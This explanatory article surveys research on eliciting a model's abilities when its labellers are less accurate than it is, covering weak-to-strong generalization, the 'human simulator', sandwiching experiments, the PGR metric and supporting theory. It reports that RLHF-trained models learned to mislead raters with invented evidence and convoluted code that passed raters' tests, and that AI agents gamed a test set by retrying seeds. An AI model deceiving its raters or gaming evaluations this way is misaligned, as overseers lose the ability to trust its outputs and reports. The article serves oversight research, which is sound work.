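# Eliciting a model's abilities when its human labellers are less accurate than it is

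## What is the problem when a model could be more accurate than its labellers?

In machine learning, elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one. Developers mostly do this by having people label each example as right or wrong, or as better or worse than another, and then training the model to agree with the labels. This works well when the labellers are reliable. But language models can be more accurate than ordinary labellers at some tasks, and a model that agrees perfectly with its labellers on those tasks will repeat their mistakes. The problem is how to get the model to give its best answers when the only labels available are less accurate than those answers.

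A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text over a very large body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further, on far fewer examples, to do a particular task or behave in a particular way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used form of fine-tuning. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. People rate a set of the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate the ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Developers use a reward model because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much. Ground truth means the correct answers. Experimenters often have them,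 for instance because several people worked on each question without a time limit, but a training method for very hard tasks cannot rely on their being available.

### Drawing out an ability and teaching one

A reviewer at a software company might mark programs written by a model as correct or incorrect. She can read the short programs line by line, but she judges the long ones by skimming them and running them on two or three inputs. Her marks become the labels for the next round of training. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the company's research on this problem, describes an extreme case in which a model writes millions of lines of new code that even experts could hardly understand.

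How much the labeller's mistakes matter depends on what her labels are for. If the model did not already represent what makes a program correct, it could learn this only from her labels, and it would have little chance of learning anything about long programs that she does not know herself. In elicitation, however, pretraining has already exposed the model to a great deal of code, so it may already represent whether a program does what its user wanted, along with many other properties such as the program's length and style. The labels then only need to indicate which of these properties the developers are interested in, and fairly rough labels might be enough for that.

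In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) base their hopes on the intuition that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions. This seems reasonable, though a model could perhaps write good code and still represent the code's correctness in a form that is hard to elicit.

Whether elicitation can work depends partly on salience, which is how readily a model represents and uses a concept without being taught it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a preference with about as little salience as possible. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, defined that one as the better poem, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the pairs without any examples of the preference. It did no better than chance.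 The model presumably has some concept of what makes a poem good, but that concept has nothing to do with the sun. Someone would have to tell the model about the preference, which is at least partly teaching, and no elicitation method can replace that.

The same researchers also tried a task where the model was more accurate than people. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five human annotators reached an accuracy of about 60%. The model reached 80% when the researchers gave it correct labels to learn from, but its accuracy was below 80% when they gave it the annotators' labels, which were right only 53.8% of the time on the training examples. The human labels therefore failed to elicit an ability the model had. The task is narrow and there were only five annotators, but a model can evidently already be more accurate than its labellers.

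### What a model may learn from flawed labels

The software company wants its model to learn whether programs are correct, but the model could equally well learn from the reviewer's marks to predict what the reviewer would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls a model that has learned this a human simulator.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault. A model operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and it chooses actions by predicting what the security camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and say whether it looks good. Some sequences of actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The prediction model must in some sense represent this tampering, since otherwise it could not predict the video so well. The developers therefore add a component,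 the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer.

Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that such training could produce. The direct translator puts what the prediction model has inferred about the room into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. In simple situations, the two give identical answers. But when the actions become too intricate for people to follow, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well, because a person watching would think so.

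As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has a reviewer mark 800 short programs and 200 long ones as correct or incorrect. She marks them all accurately except for 60 long programs, which she passes despite bugs she could not have seen. A model that judges correctness perfectly will agree with 940 of her marks, while a human simulator that predicts her verdicts perfectly will agree with all 1,000. Training rewards agreement, so it favours the human simulator, and every mistake she makes adds to that advantage. If the company trains only on the 800 short programs, both models will agree with every label. The labels then favour neither model, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious way to tell which one training would find.

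The 60 mistakes are systematic errors, meaning they follow a pattern (long program, hidden bug) that a model could learn. If she had made 60 random slips of the mouse instead, a model could match them only by memorising each one.

A model may also learn a pattern that is neither correctness nor the reviewer's opinion. Perhaps the correct programs in her sample happened to be tidily laid out, with many comments. Tidiness might then match 900 of the marks, fewer than correctness or her opinion would, but the model could still learn it if it is much easier to learn. The model would then misjudge correct programs that are untidy, including ones the reviewer would easily have marked correctly.

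Which of these a model ends up with again depends partly on salience. If correctness is highly salient to the model, that helps the developers. But people's opinions may be salient too, as models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues raise this as a weakness of their experiments, in which small models took the place of human labellers. It has probably never been very useful for a large model to represent the characteristic errors of a small one, but future models are likely to represent human behaviour very well, so imitating their labellers may be easier for them.

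### Raters misled by the models they trained

So far the model has only copied the reviewer's mistakes, but in RLHF the ratings also shape what it writes next. If the reviewer tends to pass a certain kind of faulty program, a model can earn more approval by writing more of them. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens under ordinary training, when nobody is trying to produce a deceptive model.

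The researchers used two tasks for which they had the ground truth. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a hard puzzle, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the puzzle's tests, which numbered 34 on average. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small at the time. For the question task, the researchers trained two reward models, one on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.

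The researchers had too few human judgements of the programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in. A pilot study had found that people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the stand-in rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. The programming model therefore never trained directly on human ratings, but the stand-in tracked them fairly well. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another.

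The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions for each task. The raters did not know which model an output came from. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
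|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases while correctness barely changed. Raters on the question task were choosing between two answers, so their error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. The raters did not put in less effort after the training. On programs, they spent slightly longer than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

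The raters' comments and the models' outputs suggest how this happened. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, picked out fragments of the passage that supported its answer, and argued consistently, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the raters gave up reading them and relied on tests, and the programs could pass every test a rater had written. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program, whose error the raters could easily find, passed 58.3%.

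When the researchers trained with the ground truth as the reward instead, the models' correctness did improve, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The models could therefore have improved, but training with the flawed reward did not elicit that improvement.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, did little better than chance at detecting the wrong programs from the model trained with ordinary RLHF. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

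The results are from 2024 and from small models, and the raters were weak mainly because they had limited time. The models were not superhuman, and raters with an hour for each program would surely have caught more. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill or time, so we can't tell from the study how quickly the effect would fade with better raters. But the study is fairly direct evidence that ordinary training can turn a rater's weak spots into a model's habits, because real people made the judgements and the researchers knew the right answers.

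### Output that experts cannot readily check

More time helps less when the work is hard for anyone to follow. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI warned that some of the many results without a Lean version could contain errors.

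The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to turn out to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

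A mathematician reading one of the unchecked manuscripts is in much the same position as the reviewer with a long program. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Seven struck him as relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician, writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

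Mathematics is a favourable case because Lean can supply something close to ground truth about whether a proof holds. Even there, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that people have to judge the assumptions and significance of a result. Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. Expert ratings for training a model in those subjects would be slow to collect, and some would be wrong.

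The software company, for its part, has roughly four options:

- It can train on the reviewer's marks, mistakes included, and look for ways of training that make the model learn past the errors. Burns and colleagues tried this with small models as the labellers, and scored each attempt by the share of the gap between labeller and model that it closed.
- It can ask her to mark only the short programs, where she is reliable, and hope that what the model learns there carries over to the long ones.
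- It can help her to judge better, for instance by having another model point out likely faults or by splitting a long program into parts that she can check.
- It can do without her marks and have the model produce its own labels, which is only promising if the model already has a salient idea of what a correct program is.

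## How is success measured when people cannot check the answers?

The software company cannot tell whether any of these options worked by testing models against the reviewer's marks, because the human simulator would outscore a model that judges correctness perfectly. To rank the two properly, the company would need correct marks for the 60 programs that the reviewer wrongly passed, and if it could get those, it could have trained on them in the first place.

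Researchers mostly measure success by choosing tasks whose answers they know and hiding those answers from the training method. This lets them score the method, but only on tasks where it wasn't really needed. They still have to infer whether it would do as well on tasks that nobody can check.

### Non-experts supervise and experts grade

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at a task and one more capable. The motivating example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had learned far more about symptoms and remedies than the average Reddit user knows, but did not reliably give the best advice it could.

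In a sandwiching experiment, researchers first fine-tune a model with demonstrations and feedback from experts to see how well it can do the task. They then try to match that result using only a procedure that non-experts can carry out. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people who know only English might supervise translation from French using only a dictionary. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's stricter rule that no data from the experts should enter the training. This seems right, because nobody could supply such data for a model better than every expert.

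Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and the experts grade it only afterwards. In the outer loop, the researchers use the grades to improve the method, then start again. The aim is a method that succeeds on the first pass through the inner loop, because no experts could point out a superhuman model's failures.

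In their simplified version of the experiment, participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and did not train it. Stored answer keys replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other, QuALITY, used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. (A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested limiting people's time as an easy way to turn capable people into non-experts.) Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

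| Who answered | Exam questions, % correct | Story questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model were more accurate than either the people or the model alone, but much less accurate than the experts. The expert figure for the exam questions is a guess about how a committee of specialists would do. The results are from a 2022 model, and they matter here mainly as evidence that such an experiment can be run.

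The participants had an easier task than real supervisors would, because they saw the correct answer after each question and could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. This probably didn't teach them much, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first half of the questions and the second. The researchers also dropped one of the five participants from each task, because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. The exclusion fits the design, which calls for supervisors weaker than the model, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

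The answer key proved necessary because participants were overconfident. Access to the model raised their average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Non-experts who stop when they feel sure will therefore sometimes stop too early, and in a real case they would have no answer key to check against.

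Sandwiching also needs someone who is better than the model. Cotra was very unsure what to do once no such person exists, but expected that techniques would have a good chance of still working if they had already let less capable people reproduce experts' judgements in several fields. This expectation is reasonable, but a sandwiching experiment cannot test it.

### A small model in place of the person

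Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Burns and colleagues replaced the person with a small model, which allows them to run the whole experiment on computers, with any task that has an answer key. It takes three training runs:

1. They train the small model on ground truth, using half of the data, and have it label the other half. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions are the weak labels.
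2. They train a large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which is meant to represent everything the large model can do on the task.

They then test all three on questions that none of them trained on, and work out the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

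If the weak supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 if it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. It can also be negative, if the student is less accurate than its supervisor, or above 1, if the student beats the ceiling.

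Calculating performance gap recovered (PGR) requires ground truth to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model and grade the results, so a company could not calculate it for a task that nobody can check. The company would have to rely on a method's scores on other tasks and assume that small models make roughly the same kinds of mistakes as people, which is doubtful.

The PGR is also sensitive to measurement error when the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling is small. Suppose the supervisor is 78% accurate and the ceiling is 80%. A student at 79% has a PGR of 0.5, but a one-point error in its measured accuracy would move the PGR to 0 or 1. An error of $e$ points shifts the PGR by $e$ divided by the gap, so if the gap were 20 points, a one-point error would shift it by only 0.05.

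One point is not much noise. With 1,000 test questions and a true accuracy of 79%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 points. Part of this cancels when all three models answer the same questions, since a set that happens to be easy will help all of them. But the supervisor's and the ceiling's accuracies are noisy too. If the ceiling run in this example came out at 79% instead of 80%, the student's PGR would go from 0.5 to 1 with no change in the student.

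EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models. On 4 of its 25 datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover, and it left these datasets out. It also had to cut some extremely low PGRs off one of its graphs. Its figures are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues because it calculated PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

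### Tasks where the record is better than the judges

Some tasks have recorded answers that no expert had to work out, such as the gender of a blog post's author or whether a program passes a hidden set of tests. Real people can be the weak supervisors on these tasks without a second, more accurate group to supply the answers.

Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best move in a position. Their supervisors were again small models. They used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, 50,000 more to train the student, and 5,000 to test the student.

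The chess results also show that the three numbers in the PGR formula are not enough to tell whether training helped. The large models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so they could solve some puzzles with no further training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, training sometimes made the student less accurate. The PGR does not measure this drop, because it compares the trained student with its supervisor and not with the same model before training.

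Cotra was wary of tasks like this for another reason. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people, learned from who won each game, which a computer can determine exactly, so its ability was easy to draw out. This is harder for what Cotra calls fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, where nobody can write down a rule for scoring the output. A recorded answer makes a task easy to measure but less like the tasks that people worry about. That may not matter much for testing whether a student gets past its supervisor's mistakes, but it matters more if the method relies on a single right answer.

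### Checks that need no answers

People can sometimes catch a model in a mistake without knowing the truth. If a model gives a 70% chance that some event will happen by 2030 and a 60% chance that it will happen by 2035, at least one of these forecasts must be wrong, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions of this general kind in a chess program's evaluations of positions and moves, forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and language models' predictions in legal cases, including bail decisions. They found clear inconsistencies in all three areas. Inconsistencies were rare on ordinary inputs, especially in chess, but they found many more when they deliberately searched for inputs that would cause them. The chess result is probably the most interesting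 for superhuman models, since few people could have disputed any single evaluation. The language models are now old, so their rates of inconsistency are weak evidence about current models.

Failing a consistency check shows that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one, but passing is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because wrong answers can also be consistent. Suppose a model gives each statement a probability of being true, and the check is whether the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. If we subtract every probability from 1, so that 90% becomes 10%, the new probabilities pass the check exactly as well as the old ones, but a model that was right about 90% of the statements is now right about only 10%. A human simulator could also do well on such checks if the people it imitates have consistent but mistaken beliefs.

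Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Burns and colleagues rewarded student models for giving the same answer to a question and a rephrased version of it, and found no improvement on the tasks they tested. Consistency checks are most useful for finding errors when no answer key exists, and a developer could reasonably refuse to rely on a model that fails them.

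### What a PGR score can hide

PGR has become the usual way of reporting results in this field, so its limitations affect much of the evidence. The simplest is that an unreliable model can score highly. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 78% accuracy has a PGR of 0.9 but still gets more than one answer in five wrong.

The ceiling causes more trouble. It is supposed to represent everything the large model can do, but in practice it is just the accuracy that one training run reached. If researchers train the ceiling model badly and it reaches 74% instead of 80%, the PGR of a student at 70% with a supervisor at 60% rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The choice of training method alone can make a larger difference. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues averaged 82% accuracy by fine-tuning the large model on ground truth, but only 72% by training a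 probe on its activations with ground truth. With those ceilings, the same hypothetical student would have a PGR of 0.45 and 0.83 respectively.

A change that helps the student may also raise the ceiling. For the reward-modelling task, the researchers trained the student further on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. This improved both the student and the ceiling model, which was trained on the true preferences. They therefore compared the student with the improved ceiling, since using the old one would have overstated the method's benefit. The PGR still rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

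Even with a good ceiling, PGRs are hard to compare between models. In an image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The second student classified images more accurately, and its PGR was lower only because it had more ability left to draw out.

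PGR also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Two students can be equally accurate, and so have the same PGR, even if one has low confidence in most of its wrong answers and the other has 99% confidence in every answer. The software company would much prefer the first, because the reviewer could spend her time on the programs where the model's confidence was low.

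Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a limit on how far a student's calibration can depart from its supervisor's. Let $d$ be the average disagreement between the two models' predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). The two calibration errors, on a scale from 0 to 2, can differ by at most

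$$2\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}.$$

If the student copies the supervisor exactly, $d$ is 0 and the student has the same calibration as the supervisor. As the two disagree more, which they must if the student is to improve much, the limit becomes too loose to guarantee anything. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, larger students tended to be worse calibrated, and as the supervisor got larger, the student's calibration error fell at first and then rose again. These models are tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. But calibration clearly can worsen while accuracy improves. With the model's help, Bowman and colleagues' participants became more accurate on the exam questions, but their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points.

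The last weakness comes from how researchers choose what to report. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good methods, and each measured accuracy has random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best-looking method will on average appear about 1.9 points better than it is. This adds nearly 0.1 to its PGR if the gap is 20 points, and more than 0.9 if the gap is 2 points. The team has used the ground truth to choose a method, though not to train one, and people supervising a superhuman model could not choose that way.

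Burns and colleagues admit that they scored students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a precaution, they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks, and tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. They also measured the effect of using ground truth for one choice, when to stop training. A student's accuracy often rises early in training and then falls as it picks up the supervisor's errors. Using ground truth to decide when to stop gave a PGR about 0.05 higher on reward modelling than at the end of training, and about 0.15 higher on the language tasks. They call this cheating and do not count it as a method.

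The temptation to choose methods by their test scores grows when scoring is easy. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. The researchers concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. They recommend testing any method found this way on datasets not used in the search. EleutherAI points out that in actual use, even if a model happens to generalise well from poor labels, somebody has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than the labels.

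### Questions to ask of a claimed result

- Who held the correct answers, and did any of them influence the training, the settings or the decision when to stop?
- What were the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, and on how many test questions? A PGR without these is hard to interpret.
- Did the ceiling get the same care and the same extra training as the student?
- How accurate was the large model with a simple prompt, before anyone trained it?
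- How many methods, settings and random seeds did the researchers try, and does the reported score come from tasks and models that they had not used to choose among them?
- How often is the student still wrong, and how confident is it when it is?
- If the evidence is that the model's answers are consistent, would a model that is consistently wrong have passed as well?

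## How can a model end up more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

Suppose the software company's reviewer marks 70% of programs correctly, and the company can train a student on as many of her marks as it likes. The student's accuracy then depends on which programs she gets wrong.

A labeller who marks programs with 70% accuracy might make random errors, so that every program has a 30% chance of getting the wrong mark. The right mark is then always the likelier one, and a model that learns to give the likelier mark will be right every time. Or she might always be wrong about a recognisable 30% of programs, such as those that run several tasks at once. A model that fits her marks perfectly will be wrong about the same programs. She could also make both kinds of error. If she is always wrong about a recognisable 20% of programs and makes random errors on 12.5% of the rest, her accuracy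 is again 70%, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. The model will correct the random errors and copy the systematic ones.

| Reviewer's errors | Reviewer's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Marks the student disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 30% of all programs | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Systematic, on 30% of programs | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Systematic on 20%, random on 12.5% of the rest | 70% | 80% | 10% |

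In each row the student's gain equals its disagreement with the reviewer, because every disagreement corrects a mistake. A real student will also get some programs wrong that she got right, so in general

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{student right, labeller wrong}) - P(\text{student wrong, labeller right}).$$

Much of the theory looks for conditions that keep the last term small.

The example is idealised in two ways. With a limited number of marks, a large student can memorise the random errors too. Whether an error is recognisable also depends on the student. If a pattern of errors is too complicated for one student to learn, it affects that student as random errors would, but a more capable student might learn and copy it.

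### Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found something close to the random case in chess. They trained small, 50-million-parameter language models on written records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record and were not given the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, to establish its own rating.

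The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among its options. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts the players in its data would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% divide evenly among six bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time, like the players. Near 0, it finds the best move almost every time, because only 10% of players choose any one bad move. Sampling at a low temperature is in effect a vote among the players, which the best move can win without a majority.

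Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised model sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot have a higher expected score than the best player in its data, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position.

In an analysis of 100 games by the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by about 2 points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish ranked first 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea that the improvement comes mainly from the vote removing occasional blunders.

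A vote makes things worse when many people make the same mistake. If 45% of players make the same mistake and only 40% find the best move, the model will make that mistake every time at a temperature near 0. Something like this may be why the model limited to 1500 did not play above its limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its data were less varied than in the other two datasets. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. This is plausible, but they could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which left out most of the middle of the game.

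These models had no chess ability before they saw the games, so the training taught them a skill rather than eliciting one. They learned to choose better moves than any one player did, but only moves that the players collectively favoured. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), calls this route skill denoising and adds two others. In skill selection, the data come from people with different specialities who mostly write about what they know, so the model can learn the best-informed answer on each subject. In skill generalization, the model combines what different experts know. The argument is that models tend to learn simple explanations, and that combining the experts' knowledge becomes the simplest explanation when the data are varied enough. The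 experiments used a controlled, artificial setting. The framework leaves out what the researchers call skill discovery, presumably acquiring a skill that none of the model's sources had.

### Mistakes that would be costly to copy

When the supervisor is a small model, it repeats its mistakes when it labels the same example again, so averaging repeated labels doesn't remove them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows how a student model can still correct such mistakes by learning from similar examples.

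Suppose the reviewer passes one program with a hidden bug but correctly fails ten similar programs where the same bug is easier to see. A student that treats similar programs alike will either pass all eleven or fail all eleven. It agrees with her most often by failing them all, including the one she wrongly passed.

The theory needs two conditions. First, the student must give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, which for text could be paraphrases. Second, the wrongly labelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, which Lang and colleagues measure with a number $c$. For any sizeable set of correctly labelled examples that the student might get right, the share of wrongly labelled examples with a neighbour in the set is at least $c$ times the set's share of all correctly labelled examples. If $c$ is 0.9 and the set contains half of the correctly labelled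 examples, at least 45% of the wrongly labelled ones have a neighbour in it.

Let $a$ be the supervisor's error rate on one class of examples, such as the programs that really are faulty, and $d$ the share of its labels there that the student disagrees with. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, and $d$ is not too large, then

$$\text{student's error} \le d + a\,(1 - 1.5c).$$

With $a = 0.10$, $d = 0.10$ and $c = 0.9$, the student's error is at most 0.10 − 0.035 = 0.065, compared with 0.10 for the supervisor. If the student agreed with every label, so that $d = 0$, the limit would be −0.035. An error rate cannot be negative, so a student that meets the conditions cannot agree with every label.

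Similar reasoning applies to examples the supervisor leaves unlabelled. A student can be accurate on these if they have enough neighbours among the correctly labelled examples. A tighter limit on the student's error also requires them to have neighbours among the wrongly labelled examples, in roughly the right proportion. If the reviewer marks only short programs, the student's accuracy on long ones would depend on how many of them resemble short ones in a way the student picks up on.

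Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a very crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contained "horrible" more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of the text. The table shows the student's highest error in five training runs.

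| Reviews | Rule's error | Limit from the theory | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, no label | – | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, no label | – | 33% | 29% |

The same student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The theory accounts for this difference, since the estimate of $c$ was 0.85 for the negative reviews and only 0.50 for the positive ones. However, this evidence comes from one dataset with an unusually simple supervisor, and the researchers could estimate $c$ only by a rough search.

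The choice of student also mattered. A student that only counts words could learn the rule exactly by using only the words "incredible" and "horrible". It would repeat all of the rule's mistakes and have no basis for classifying reviews with neither word. A student therefore corrects its supervisor's mistakes only if it can't fit them or if training discourages it from fitting them. This is a little worrying for larger models, which can fit more of them.

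### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simpler result for tasks where the answer is a number, such as a quality score. Let $t$ be the true score, $w$ the weak label and $s$ the student's answer, and let $E$ stand for the average over examples. Under their assumptions,

$$E(s-t)^2 \le E(w-t)^2 - E(s-w)^2.$$

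The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. These figures are average squared differences, so an error of 0.20 does not mean that one answer in five is wrong.

The result needs four assumptions:

- Error and disagreement are both average squared differences.
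- If the student could learn either of two functions, it could also learn any weighted average of them. Mathematicians call such a set of functions convex. This holds when developers train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed representation, but generally not when they fine-tune the whole network.
- One of the functions that the student could learn gives the true answers.
- The student finds the function closest to the weak labels, with unlimited data.

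Suppose, for example, that there are only two programs, that both truly deserve 0.5, and that the student's representation treats them as identical, so it has to give both the same score. If the supervisor gives them 0.9 and 0.3, the student gets closest by giving both 0.6. The supervisor's error is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10, the disagreement between student and supervisor is 0.09, and the student's error is 0.01, which is exactly the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. But if the supervisor gives both programs 0.9, the student can match it. Their disagreement is then 0, and the student's error is 0.16, the same as the supervisor's.

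The proof begins by expanding the supervisor's error:

$$E(w-t)^2 = E(w-s)^2 + E(s-t)^2 + 2E[(w-s)(s-t)].$$

If the last term were negative, the student could get closer to the weak labels by moving its answers slightly towards the truth. The second and third assumptions guarantee that it can make this move, but under the fourth, it is already as close to the weak labels as it can get. The last term is therefore at least zero, which proves the result.

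In this setting, whether the supervisor's errors are random or systematic matters only through its effect on how much the student disagrees with the supervisor. The student removes whatever part of the error it cannot express, and any disagreement with the supervisor moves it closer to the truth.

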